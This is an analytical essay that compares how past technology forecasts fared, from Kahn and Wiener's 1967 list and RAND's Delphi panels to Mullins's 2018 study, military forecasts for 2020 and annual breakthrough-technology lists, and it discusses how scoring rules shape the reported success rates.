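Two of the four worst-rated forecasts concern human hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months or years. The other two are the item on nuclear explosives and an inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles. Because Kahn and Wiener listed hibernation twice, they failed twice on one idea, much as Japan's surveys counted the unsolved problem of cancer metastasis seven times.

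Some of these forecasts were more plausible than others. Nobody knew how to make a person hibernate, but the United States had already shown that nuclear explosives could move earth, in a 1962 test that blasted a large crater in the Nevada desert. Even so, nuclear explosives never became an ordinary way to dig.

It is hard to say whether 45% is a good score because, as Muehlhauser points out, nobody in 1967 asked other experts how likely the same hundred innovations were. Kahn and Wiener may have forecast better than their contemporaries, or they may have listed what engineers already expected.

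### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

A success rate of 45% would be respectable for a list of long shots. Muehlhauser argues that Kahn and Wiener expected about twice that.

Muehlhauser first cites a remark on the page before the list, where Kahn and Wiener write that for each item there is a responsible opinion giving it "a great likelihood" of being achieved before 2000, usually long before. They add, "We would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." On the plainest reading, they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true, and they were wrong about half the list. Muehlhauser compares this with experiments on general knowledge. When untrained people say they are 90% sure of the answer to a medium or hard question, they are right 70% to 80% of the time.

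Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that they agreed with 90–95% of the opinions, each of which gave an innovation "a great likelihood", or something like 65% to 90%. They should then have expected between about 59 and 86 successes, plus any among the few items on which they disagreed. They would still have been overconfident, but with the lower estimate the error shrinks from about 45 items to about 14.

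Muehlhauser uses a second list, which follows the first, to choose between the readings. It contains 25 "less likely but important possibilities", and Kahn and Wiener explain that by "less likely" they mean "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". An even-money bet has odds of 1:1, so a factor of five either way gives odds from 1:5 to 5:1, which are probabilities from 1/6 to 5/6, or about 17% to 83%. If everything on the main list was more likely than everything on the second list, each of the hundred innovations must have had a probability above 83%. Muehlhauser takes this as support for the plainest reading.

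This argument is weakest in assuming that the two lists can't overlap. Kahn and Wiener could have thought the second list less likely as a group, while rating its most likely items about as highly as the least likely ones on the main list. "Give or take a factor of five" also sounds more like a rough estimate than a calculated boundary. Still, it is difficult to treat the main list as idle speculation. Kahn and Wiener described even-money bets as "substantially less likely" than the items on it, so they can hardly have expected fewer than half of those items to come true.

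The items depended on one another, so the score does not mean that the forecasters made some fifty separate mistakes. Someone who wrongly assumed that governments would keep spending heavily on space and nuclear technology, for example, would have misjudged many items at once. If each item had had an independent 85% chance of coming true, a score as low as 45 would have been almost impossible.

### Other gradings of the same book

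Hines, a futurist who coordinates the University of Houston's graduate programme in foresight, regraded the hundred innovations because Albright's result surprised him. By their own count, he and his colleagues had been about 67% accurate in their forecasts, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%. Hines tried to grade strictly and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25% had come close.

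His result is useful because he had hoped for a higher one. It also allows a more generous test of whether Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. If every near miss counts as a success, the success rate is 74%, still below the 83% that Muehlhauser derives from the second list. On the milder reading, though, 74% would be about what Kahn and Wiener expected.

Another reader graded the 135 items in three of the book's tables and counted 27 hits and 22 partial hits. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which Open Philanthropy commissioned, checked 32 forecasts from the book and found that 12 had come true at about the right time.

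| Who graded | Forecasts graded | What counted as a success | Successes | Near or partial successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright's eight judges | 100 | Average score of 2 or lower | about 45% | no such grade |
| Hines | the same 100 | Clearly occurred by 2000 | 49% | 25% |
| A reader of the book | 135 | A hit | 20% | 16% |
| Mullins | 32 | Arrived within a window around the forecast date | 37.5% | not counted |

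The reader's rate is low partly because the pool is larger. It seems to include the main hundred items, the 25 that Kahn and Wiener thought less likely, and ten others. But the larger pool can't explain all of the difference from Hines. Even if all the reader's hits came from the main list, only 27% of that list would be full hits, against Hines's 49%. The two must have used different standards to separate full hits from partial ones.

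Mullins's rate differs for other reasons. She drew on the whole book, included forecasts about populations and economies as well as technology, and left out any that her team couldn't verify. She counted a forecast as correct only if the event fell within the forecast's own range of dates or, if it gave no range, missed the predicted date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For a forecast made in 1967 that names only the year 2000, the window runs from about 1990 to 2010. Albright's judges would count an innovation that arrived in 1985 as a success and one that arrived in 2005 as a failure, while Mullins would do the opposite.

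Mullins's figure is based on only 32 forecasts, so chance alone could move it by about fifteen percentage points in either direction, and it doesn't contradict Albright's. Mullins's researchers also reported that 40% of the book's forecasts needed at least moderate interpretation before they could be checked. The fairest summary is that a little under half of the main list arrived on time, and perhaps another quarter came close.

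### RAND's score and two lists from the 1970s

Gordon and Helmer's forecasts did worse under the same rules. Mullins counts 11 successes out of 61, or 18%. Her table gives 16.4%, which would be 10 out of 61 and appears to be an error. The forecasts probably did worse because most of RAND's items had their own dates, so the panels had to get the timing of each one right, whereas Kahn and Wiener only had to name things that would exist by 2000.

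The panels' own probabilities also imply a low score. If an item had an even chance of arriving within 20 years and a 90% chance within 36, the extra 40 percentage points are spread over 16 years, at about 2.5 points a year. The 30% window extends six years on either side of the forecast date, and each side covers about 15 points. A panel whose probabilities were exactly right would therefore see only around 30% of such items arrive inside the window. If Mullins instead used the range between the panel's quartiles, which was usually wider, the figure would be nearer half. So the RAND panels did fall short, but against a standard of 30% to 50% rather than 100%.

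Some of the RAND items seem to have existed already when the panels forecast them. The panels expected soldiers to have lightweight, rocket-type personal weapons by 1984, but Mullins notes that the bazooka had been in use since 1942. They expected general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, although vaccines against individual viruses and bacteria had been generally available since the early 1900s. Under the window rule, a technology that arrived before it was forecast would count as a failure.

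The full wording of the items makes both examples less clear. The weapons panel had in mind cheap, silent plastic projectiles that a soldier could light with a match and fire singly or in groups, which is not much like a bazooka. The science panel's item was "biochemical general immunization", which could mean one treatment against many diseases rather than a vaccine for each. Mullins's researchers suspected that they were misreading such forecasts, and they probably were. Gordon and Helmer left out these details when they condensed the items into their pictures of 1984 and 2000.

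Two NASA lists from the 1970s did better. Mullins found 19 successes among 28 forecasts (68%) in *Outlook for Space* and 15 among 37 (41%) in *A Forecast of Space Technology 1980–2000*. *Outlook for Space* relied on projecting measured trends, which Mullins suggests may have helped. It probably also helped that NASA knew its own plans and paid for much of the work in the field it was forecasting, so the 68% is a poor guide to how accurate outsiders' predictions are.

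### Earlier predictions and failed markets

Earlier forecasts also had success rates below half. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans in those fifty years with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. That standard is lenient, much like counting Japan's partial realisations. Even the newest predictions had had 36 years to come true, so most of the failures would not have come true with more time.

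Wise also found that general technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that specialists did no better in their own fields than elsewhere. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. If that holds more widely, it would be a mistake to assume that a forecast of no change is safer.

In his 1989 book *Megamistakes*, marketing professor Steven Schnaars concluded that only about 20% of technological forecasts prove accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, a review in The Christian Science Monitor. That rate is almost as low as RAND's. His sources ranged from *The Year 2000* and a 1966 study by the engineering company TRW to business magazines and corporate reports.

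Many of these forecasts were about sales, so a working product was not enough to make them right. A 1972 forecast valued Goodyear's business in moving pavements at $6 billion in the 1980s. The Picturephone also fell far short of its sales forecasts. According to the passages in *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, a 1969 study for AT&T expected three million picture telephones in the United States by 1985, bringing in $5 billion, but few customers thought the picture worth the price. Schnaars's 20% is closer to the share of technologies that came into wide use than to the share that arrived at all, so one would expect it to be lower than Albright's figure.

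The results also depend on when he graded the forecasts. A 2014 blog post, *How relevant are the lessons from Megamistakes*, argues that many of the forecasts he counted as failures were mainly errors of timing. Its examples are picture phones, computerphones (a telephone and personal computer in one) and videotex, an early way of calling up information on a screen. All three had failed in the United States by 1989, although videotex had caught on in France with heavy subsidies. People now do the same things with smartphones and the web.

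The argument has some merit, but it credits the forecasters with devices they did not describe. The fax machine is a clearer test, because the product that sold was the one in the forecast. In 1968, when companies had about 4,000 machines in use for business letters, one executive predicted sales of 500,000 within a few years. Sales reached nearly 300,000 in 1987. The forecast was right that offices would one day send documents by telephone, but its timing would have been ruinous for a company that relied on it to build a factory in 1968.

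Schnaars's figure is not independent of the others, since he used Kahn and Wiener's book as one of his sources. The forecasters weren't independent of one another either. *Back to the future again*, another review of *Megamistakes*, describes his chapter on the mood of the 1960s, when the experts were nearly unanimous and found it almost impossible to think outside their own time. A dozen lists from that decade may therefore reflect little more than one shared opinion about the future.

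## Forecasts with dates, and how many came true on time

In Mullins's 2018 study, about a third of the long-range forecasts came true close to their predicted dates. Others who scored long-range technology forecasts have reported success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of the difference comes from which forecasts they picked and what they counted as success.

### The 30% window

Mullins judged the lists of the 1960s by a rule that her company had earlier applied to technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. Under the rule, an event can come early or late by up to 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeds only if the event happens between 1997 and 2003.

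Counting early arrival as failure is harsh on a forecaster who only meant "by 2000", but a company that planned its factory for 2000 would also have been unprepared for the technology to arrive in 1992.

The window widens with the length of the forecast, from three years either side at ten years to nine at thirty, so a longer forecast is more likely to come true on time by luck. Mullins estimates the chance of this by assuming that the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, the sum of her longest forecast (36 years) and the largest timing error she allowed (23). The window of a ten-year forecast covers seven of those years, counting the forecast year itself, so a blind guess succeeds 12% of the time. The window of a thirty-year forecast covers 19 years, so a blind guess succeeds 32% of the time. The average over all lengths from one to 36 years is 21%. These rates are too high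 when a technology may never arrive, because the calculation assumes that the event happens at some point in the 59 years.

The success measure is all or nothing, so Mullins also measures how far each forecast missed. The signed timing error is the year the event happened minus the year forecast. If a technology was forecast for 1990, the error is −3 if it emerged in 1987 (the forecaster was too pessimistic) and +4 if it emerged in 1994 (too optimistic). The absolute error ignores the sign. Two forecasts that miss by ten years in opposite directions have an average signed error of zero and an average absolute error of ten years, so a signed average near zero doesn't mean the dates were accurate.

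### Shorter and longer forecasts

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which Mullins co-wrote, scored about 300 technology forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives their success rate as 38% to 39% for forecasts looking up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. Fye and colleagues had removed forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, so the 14% covers forecasts of about 11 to 20 years. Mullins's blind guesser would succeed 13% to 22% of the time over the same range, which suggests that the dates on the longer forecasts were of very little use.

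Fye and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only its method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts. Forecasts based on expert opinion were the most likely to have come true at some point, whether early or late. The team concluded that expert opinion is best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

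Mullins extended the work in 2012. Her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Short-term forecasts again did better than longer ones, and six of the eight methods beat a random guess. Even using all the recorded features, the team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed.

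For her 2018 study, Open Philanthropy picked 17 documents with forecasts of ten years or more. She dropped one because it only quoted other people's forecasts. The other 16 contained 761 forecasts specific enough to assess, and she verified the outcomes of 435. Of those 435, 152 (35%) succeeded, a rate that covers forecasts about populations and economies as well as machines.

Of the 128 forecasts about technology, 47 (37%) succeeded. That rate depends heavily on one forecaster, NASA, whose two documents supplied 65 verified forecasts and 34 successes. If all of these were about technology, as the titles suggest, only 13 of the other 63 technology forecasts succeeded, or about 21%.

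This time the success rate was about the same whatever the length of the forecast, at 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. But the window for counting a forecast as correct widened with its length, so the forecasters' advantage over chance shrank. At ten years, they succeeded almost three times as often as blind guesses would. At thirty years, blind guesses would succeed 32% of the time, only slightly less often than the forecasters did.

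### Which methods did best

Mullins's results by method seem to favour measurement over opinion.

| Method | Verified forecasts | On time | Happened at all by 2018 | Average miss, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting a measured trend | 80 | 48% | 67% | 5.4 |
| Describing a trend without numbers | 37 | 41% | 69% | 7.3 |
| Computer or economic models | 109 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 50% | 6.7 |
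| Asking experts | 61 | 16% | 33% | 10.1 |

The last two columns leave out twelve extreme misses, and the average miss covers only events that happened. Two other methods had fewer than ten forecasts each.

Mullins concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess, but her test doesn't support this for the experts. The test can only show that a method's true success rate is below the guesser's 21%. With the extreme misses removed, the experts' success rate was 17%, which is not low enough to show that they are worse than the guesser but is no evidence that they are better.

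The figures are also weak evidence about experts in general. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from RAND's 1964 study, so the bottom row mostly measures how a few small panels did in one year. The top row, for measured trends, also relies heavily on one source. Half of its 38 successes came from a single NASA document, without which the success rate falls to 19 out of 52, or 37%. Most of the remaining forecasts were about urban populations or farming. A city's population in twenty years depends largely on people who are already alive, so it is unsurprising that demographers could project it.

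The table also seems to contradict the earlier finding that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen. Only a third of the events experts forecast had happened by 2018, the lowest share of any method shown. Both results can be correct, because Fye and colleagues studied mostly shorter-range forecasts from many sources, but expert predictions of whether something will happen are probably best trusted only for the next ten years or so.

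### Early as often as late

Fye and colleagues and Mullins both report that forecast dates were as likely to be too late as too early. This would matter a great deal for heralded technologies, since people usually suspect that the dates predicted for them are too early.

The finding holds only for events that happened. Timing errors could be calculated for only 236 of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's final analysis, because the other 187 events had not happened. The 236 events missed their forecast dates by about six years on average, but with early and late errors offsetting each other, they came about one year early. A technology that has not arrived by its forecast date will be late if it arrives at all. If half of the 236 events were late, about 305 of the 423 (72%) were either late or had not happened.

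That percentage is an upper estimate, because some of the 187 could not have come true late, as a forecast of a new technology can. One, for example, was that the world economy would grow by 3.5% a year through the 1990s. If growth was slower, the forecast was wrong, and it could not come true in a later year. Mullins did not look for another date when a forecast was that something would still be the case in a given year.

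RAND's panels show how misleading it can be to measure timing errors only for forecasts that came true. Of the 58 expert forecasts left in the analysis, nearly all of them RAND's, 19 had come true, on average six years early. Those errors alone make the panels look much too cautious, but the other two-thirds of the forecasts had still not come true more than half a century later.

Some of the early arrivals are doubtful too. In nine of the twelve extreme misses that Mullins set aside, the event came earlier than forecast, and in five of those it had already happened when the forecaster wrote. One forecast, made in 1975, predicted robotic technology for 1995, but its recorded arrival date is 1961. As with RAND's rocket-type weapons, the scorer and the forecaster probably meant different things by the term.

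The average delay leaves out technologies that arrive after the tally is made. In a 2018 tally, a technology forecast for 2000 can be at most 18 years late. If it arrives in 2025, the tally will already have counted it as a technology that did not arrive.

The same problem affects TechCast, an online Delphi project that William Halal founded at George Washington University. In *Forecasting the Technology Revolution*, Halal (2013) describes it as pooling background trends with the judgment of experts around the world. The National Academies explain that it asks a hundred experts when people will adopt a technology, how big its market will be and how confident they are, and updates the forecast with each new answer. Kott and Perconti report that each date is the year a technology reaches 30% adoption in industrialised countries, which is a much higher bar than arrival.

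One published figure for TechCast's average variance at ten years is three years one way and one year the other. KMWorld's *The Future of the Future* gives an average of three years either way, with a standard deviation of 4.3 years. KMWorld describes the three years as variation among the forecasts, which measures whether the experts' dates agree with one another over time. If it measured how far the forecasts missed, a three-year miss at ten years would just fit inside the 30% window, and TechCast would do far better than anyone in Mullins's collection. KMWorld also reports that "several" technologies arrived roughly within three years of the forecast, but without the number that were due and didn't arrive, these figures can't give a success rate.

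### The military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti, both then at the US Army Research Laboratory, arrived at a much higher score. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that predicted the military technology of 2020 and chose five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the writings of an Army planning project, and an adventure novel by Ralph Peters, an Army intelligence officer. From these they took 81 statements, such as a prediction that an army would use a robotic ground vehicle as a scout. They left out anything too vague to assess, such as "growing role of information", and anything they could not check without classified sources.

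Ten senior Army scientists graded statements in fields they knew, on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). At least four of them assessed each statement, making 637 assessments in all. When the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view instead of taking a simple average, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, somebody in any technologically developed country had built the complete system and qualified it through tests. A system on sale or in experimental use was also enough. Kott and Perconti chose this standard because armies often wait for a war before they field a new weapon, and they wanted to score the technology separately from the politics. The standard makes sense for planning research, but it changes what some of the forecasts mean. For example,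 the forecast for robotic scouts was that they "will be used", but the assessors required only a tested vehicle.

The average score was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 statements (81%) were at least half true. Kott and Perconti also judged that 72 of them (89%) had pointed to a direction of research that had advanced significantly and was still active. This last standard is too lenient to show whether a technology arrived. RAND's forecast of fusion power by 2000 would meet it, since fusion research has advanced and continues.

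Kott and Perconti (2025) put the accuracy at "76% or better", depending on the definition, in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a restatement for the NATO Defense College. Their data also support lower figures, since only 59 statements (73%) scored above one half and the totals imply that about 70% were entirely true. The difference is small, so partial credit matters much less here than in Japan's surveys, where it accounted for most of the successes.

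The wording of the forecasts helped more. Kott notes in a 2019 article, *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, that they concerned features rather than performance. A forecast that some tank munitions will be laser-guided does not specify their range or how much armour they can pierce, so even a poor weapon can fulfil it.

At least two of the 81 statements predicted that a technology would *not* arrive. O'Hanlon expected neither laser weapons nor electromagnetic guns on ground or air platforms, while other sources forecast both on aircraft. When a list contains a forecast and its near opposite, one of them is likely to come true whatever happens. A base rate for heralded technologies should leave out O'Hanlon's two statements because neither heralds a technology.

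Kott and Perconti find support for their result in a study of mental health care. In 1981 researchers set out 18 scenarios and predicted whether each would happen. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved correct. Here too, half the predictions were that something would not happen, and tossing a coin for each scenario would have got about nine right.

### Why the scores run from 14% to 76%

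Nobody has scored the same set of forecasts by both methods, so the gap can't be divided exactly. Mullins's data allow a rough estimate, because she recorded whether each event happened in the window and whether it happened at all.

| Scored by | Years ahead | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | about 11–20 | Inside the 30% window | 14% |
| Mullins | 11–20 | Inside the 30% window | 33% |
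| Mullins | 10 or more | Inside the 30% window | 36% |
| Mullins | 10 or more | Happened at any time up to 2018 | 56% |
| Kott and Perconti | about 20–30 | Tested system by 2020, score above one half | 73% |
| Kott and Perconti | about 20–30 | The same, as an average with partial credit | 76% |

The 36% and 56% leave out the twelve extreme misses.

The first two rows use the same rule and the same range of forecast lengths, and both come from the same company, so the 19-point gap between them is mainly due to the choice of forecasts. Mullins's documents include population projections and NASA's forecasts of its own field, while Fye and colleagues used only technology forecasts, from a wider range of sources.

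Ignoring the dates raises the success rate by another 20 points, from 36% to 56%. The window could explain at most those 20 points, and probably explains less, because Kott and Perconti did not ignore dates. They accepted anything that existed by 2020, so early arrivals passed and late ones failed. If about half of the events in Mullins's collection came after their forecast dates, the same rule would have passed only around 30% of her forecasts, fewer than passed under the window.

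Counting any arrival before the deadline as a success could still have raised the military forecasts' success rate considerably if many of them came true early. O'Hanlon, for example, forecast that a drone would carry a laser designator, a device that marks a target for guided weapons. The United States fitted designators to Predator drones during the Kosovo war in 1999, before his book came out. Under the 30% window, a technology forecast in 2000 for 2020 must arrive between 2014 and 2026, so this forecast would fail because the designator arrived far too early. Kott and Perconti's rule counts it as a success, although it shows little skill at prediction.

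That leaves about 20 points. Partial credit accounts for around three of them, and the rest must come from the lower bar and from forecasts that were easier to fulfil. These two effects are hard to separate. People close to the Army's research programmes described systems that engineers had already begun to develop, and the assessors asked only whether anyone had made one work.

When a source wrote that a technology might become available if research went well, Kott and Perconti removed the condition and graded the statement as a plain prediction, which probably lowered their score. Mullins excluded forecasts that said only "may" or "could".

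The tallies by Fye and colleagues and by Mullins are therefore the better guide to claims that a technology will be in use by a certain year. The 76% figure is more relevant to claims that somebody will have a tested system by then, provided the forecaster knows of work already under way.

### Two tallies from 2026

The most recent scoring of Japan's surveys found that only about 25% of transport forecasts were accurate. HSE University's *HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation* reports the study, in which Sukhayl Niyazov and colleagues examined 647 observations on 167 topics, from high-speed rail to autonomous vehicles. Japan's own assessors found that about 70% of topics in all fields had come true at least in part, but they included topics that came true late. The share they marked as fully realised was much closer to 25%.

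The study also casts doubt on the value of asking everyone again in a Delphi survey's second round. Accuracy was 26.4% in the first round and 23.4% in the second. With 647 observations, a difference of three points could easily be chance, so this doesn't show that the second round made forecasts worse, but there is no sign that it improved them.

Forecasts that look one year ahead do better, but by less than one might expect. The annual State of AI Report ends with predictions for the next twelve months, which its authors grade a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Many of the predictions concern business deals and government policy rather than technology. The authors also grade their own predictions, although they publish a reason for each verdict.

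They attribute their misses more to timing than to direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

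## Annual lists of breakthrough technologies, looked back on

Every year several magazines and institutions name a handful of technologies they think are about to change the world. These lists are closer to the kind of claim people make about AI than Japan's surveys are, but they seldom include dates. Most people who have reviewed old lists have picked out hits and flops without counting them. Of the ten technologies on MIT Technology Review's first list, from 2001, about eight were in practical use by 2026, five were in wide use and perhaps one had changed society.

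### How editors and panels choose

The best-known list comes from MIT Technology Review, a magazine owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The first list appeared in 2001 and the 25th in January 2026 (the magazine skipped 2002), for a total of 250 technologies. In *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2026* (2026), editor in chief Mat Honan introduces the latest ten as "poised to fundamentally alter the world". On the contents page of the same issue, the editors expect them to bring the biggest changes to people's lives "in the year ahead". Nearly every listed technology would fail that second standard, since hardly any technology alters the world within a year of someone noticing it.

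MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies 2020* (2020) says that, when choosing technologies, its editors avoid one-off tricks and overhyped gadgets and look for those that will change how people live and work. According to StudyTrails' *Explore MIT’s 10 breakthrough technologies for 2026*, Niall Firth, an executive editor, told an audience in 2026 that the editors balance three things: how many people a technology affects, how much it overturns what came before, and how deeply it changes life or work.

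The editors also prefer technologies that have already reached a milestone. eWeek's *MIT’s Top 10 Breakthrough Tech for 2025* (2025) gives regulatory approval, mass adoption and major scientific validation as examples, and names three candidates that the editors turned down that year. They rejected eVTOL aircraft because none had entered commercial operation, and AI agents, which they thought too unreliable with complex instructions. They also rejected virtual power plants, which link solar panels, batteries and turbines into one controllable supply. The United States already had about 500 of these, but the editors wanted to see more scale and smoother regulation.

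If an editor waits until a technology has cleared its hurdles before listing it, most picks should arrive. A high arrival rate would therefore be weaker evidence of foresight than the same rate for Japan's panels, which forecast up to thirty years ahead.

A place on MIT's list isn't always a prediction of success, either. The 2026 list includes embryo scoring, the genetic ranking of IVF embryos on traits such as intelligence. According to Technologies.org's *MIT Technology Review 10 Breakthrough Technologies of 2026* (2026), the editors included it because companies are selling it, not because it works as marketed. The 2021 list included digital contact tracing, phone apps meant to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. 3M Health Information Systems' blog post *AI Talk* (2021) already described the apps as having failed to achieve their goals. It would be unfair to count either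 entry as a wrong forecast if the technology disappoints.

An entry can hardly be judged late if it has no date. Technologies.org checked the 2026 list after eleven months and judged four entries clearly on track, five slower or messier than the headlines suggested, and one, the commercial space station, delayed. The magazine had written that the first station could launch in May 2026, and its builder, Vast, has since moved the launch to early 2027. Entries such as "gene resurrection" (reading the DNA of extinct species and putting some of their traits into living animals) had no comparable deadline. The check is informal and very early, and "on track" can mean little more than that companies are still announcing things. Four small nuclear reactors of new designs count as on track because they sustained a chain reaction in 2026, but none was generating power.

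### The World Economic Forum's method

The World Economic Forum has published its own annual list of ten emerging technologies for more than a decade. An international steering group of experts chose the technologies for the 2020 list, according to Scientific American, which published it. The selection for the latest list began with language models instead, according to an appendix to the Forum's *Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2026* (2026).

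Three language models from OpenAI and Google generated up to ten nominations for each of eight academic fields and thirteen industries. Their instructions required technologies that were realistic and applicable, not theoretical. A "trendiness" score then measured how often the concepts behind each technology had appeared in academic articles over ten years. Using these scores and advice from its specialists, the Forum cut more than 1,200 nominations to about 80. Outside researchers helped reduce those to 20, and an advisory council voted on the final list in two 90-minute meetings.

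The council also saw a score for business traction, in which funding counted for 45%, the number of active companies for 30% and recent acceleration for 25%. A technology therefore does better if researchers already write about it and investors already fund it. Such a technology is probably more likely to come into use. But fashionable ideas that fail also attract money and attention, so the same scores could fill the list with technologies at the peak of their hype.

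The Forum excludes any technology it has featured before. This prevents the double counting that occurred in Japan's surveys, but it also means later panels never return to a stalled technology and give it a new date. Anyone scoring the lists has to find out separately what became of each technology.

The published lists contain only the ten winners, but the 1,200 rejected names could be more useful for judging the panel's skill. If the winners did no better over the next decade than the candidates rejected at the last stage, the panel would have shown no skill at choosing, no matter how many of its picks succeeded.

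Some of the Forum's experts give dates for their predictions in interviews. In an article about emerging technologies, the World Economic Forum (2021) quoted one who expected regulators to certify some smaller electric planes as early as 2023, starting with two-seat trainers. The European regulator had already certified a two-seat electric trainer, the Pipistrel Velis Electro, in June 2020. Even this dated prediction is hard to score, because the expert may have meant other models, other countries or something larger.

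### What became of MIT's picks

In 2021, twenty years after the first list, MIT Technology Review's editor at large, David Rotman, reviewed how its ten technologies had fared. 3M Health Information Systems' summary calls brain-machine interfaces and flexible transistors busts, and reports that data mining and natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language) had thrived. It doesn't assess the other six.

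3M's blogger seems too harsh in judging that brain-machine interfaces were in pretty much the same state in 2021 as in 2001. The leading experiments in 2001 used monkeys, but from 2004 paralysed volunteers moved cursors on a screen with signals from implants in their brains. The technology was still a long way from ordinary medical use in 2021.

Duarte and Zhang (2025), in *techno-optimism and the flop*, classify the same technology as possibly dormant, with a chance of enormous impact later. They praise the magazine's look back at its first list for acknowledging some failures and examining how the editors had picked, but criticise it for drawing no lessons for future lists. They would like the magazine to assess its flops regularly and look for patterns in its mistakes. For example, the editors may expect too much of drugs that do well in first trials, follow the media's enthusiasms, or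 favour technologies that suit their own readers. Duarte and Zhang offer these as suggestions for research and don't test them.

They name several flops:

- Mobile 3D (2010) was to give phones three-dimensional interfaces.
- Nano Healing (2007) was to close open wounds instantly, at accident sites and in surgery.
- Car-to-Car Communication (2015) was to let vehicles exchange signals. Self-driving cars have had some success since, but not because cars talk to each other any better.
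- Project Loon (2015) was to bring the internet to remote places from balloons. Google closed it in 2021.

Other picks are harder to classify. Facebook's Timeline (2012) mattered a good deal, but only briefly. Natural language processing made the list in 2001, two decades before its largest successes, which came from methods that few people were using at the time.

Duarte and Zhang's main explanation for failure is that another technology can reach the same goal first. Loon failed, but Starlink's satellites now serve many of the places that its balloons were meant to reach. Duarte and Zhang propose that the editors state the goal of every technology they pick, so that readers can see what it is for and what might replace it.

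The success rate depends on whether one counts technologies or goals. MIT Technology Review listed Loon, a project to deliver internet access by balloon, and in 2020 it listed satellite mega-constellations such as Starlink. Loon failed and the satellites succeeded, so one of the two technologies worked. But both had the same goal of bringing the internet to remote places, and that goal has largely been met. Both counts are valid, but counting technologies is more useful to someone deciding whether to invest in balloons, while counting goals is more useful to someone asking whether remote villages will get the internet.

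Fábio Duarte returned to the subject in an opinion article for the magazine in January 2026. The article grew out of a course he teaches at MIT with James Scott. It discusses why some of the breakthroughs failed and how to turn those failures around, according to *Flipping Flops*, from MIT's urban studies and planning department (DUSP).

None of these look-backs includes a success rate. Duarte and Zhang write that there have been many flops and that many picks never left the laboratory, but naming four failures out of 240 technologies doesn't show how common failure was, especially since people who set out to explain flops start by looking for them.

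### Counting sales and treatments

The technology researcher Jeffrey Funk came closer to scoring such lists systematically in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*. He checked how large the markets for MIT Technology Review's early picks were years later and found that few had become large. The magazine had also missed technologies whose markets grew very large.

The editors have partly answered the criticism about missed markets. MIT Technology Review's *Other People's Breakthrough Technologies* (2013) compared the magazine's list with one from the consulting firm McKinsey, which included the mobile internet and cloud computing. The magazine explained that it chooses specific technologies rather than overall trends like these. This reasonably explains why the cloud wasn't on the list, but not why the technologies the editors chose sold so little. The distinction also fits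 the first list poorly, since "data mining" and "biometrics" are about as broad as "the cloud".

Market size is also an imperfect measure of success. It is closest to the wide-use rung of the ladder, but it favours expensive products. The malaria vaccine, which the magazine picked in 2022, could save many lives but bring in little money, because the people who need it most are poor. Funk's measurements also stopped in the 2010s, before chatbots turned natural language processing into a major business. His result therefore gives good reason to doubt that a typical pick becomes a big industry within ten or fifteen years, but less reason to doubt that it arrives.

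A Gizmodo writer tried a simpler test on medical research, going back to Scientific American's 2005 coverage after ten years and looking up each discovery. The writer chose the magazine because it is sober and scientists often write for it. Only 2 of the 16 medical discoveries (about 13%) had led to a drug or a hospital procedure. The top item, a stem-cell breakthrough, turned out to be a fraud. Several companies had closed, the FBI had raided one place, and many technologies were still on the verge of working.

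Sixteen cases is a small sample, and ten years is a short time in medicine, where a new drug often takes longer than that to get from the laboratory through trials and approval. A second check in 2025 might well have found more successes. Still, someone who read those articles in 2005 and expected treatments within a decade would have been wrong in about seven cases out of eight.

Unlike MIT's first list, Time magazine's best inventions of 2001 were mostly products rather than fields of research. Terence Eden's *Looking Back at the Best Inventions of 2001* reviews a selection of them a quarter of a century later, but doesn't calculate a success rate. The Segway, a self-balancing electric scooter that Steve Jobs had said could be bigger than the personal computer, arrived on schedule and now mainly carries tourists. A hormonal contraceptive ring is still in regular use. Digital satellite radio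 survives in North America but hardly anywhere else, and jackets with built-in heating sell for £30.

Products can be hard to judge even when the inventor already has something to show. Time announced a disposable mobile phone that would go on sale in December 2001. A reader of Eden's post points out that the examples shown to the press were Nokia phones in a new plastic shell, and that the company seems not to have released a product until 2008. By then, cheap SIM cards for travellers had removed most of the reason to buy one.

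### How many technologies complete the Hype Cycle

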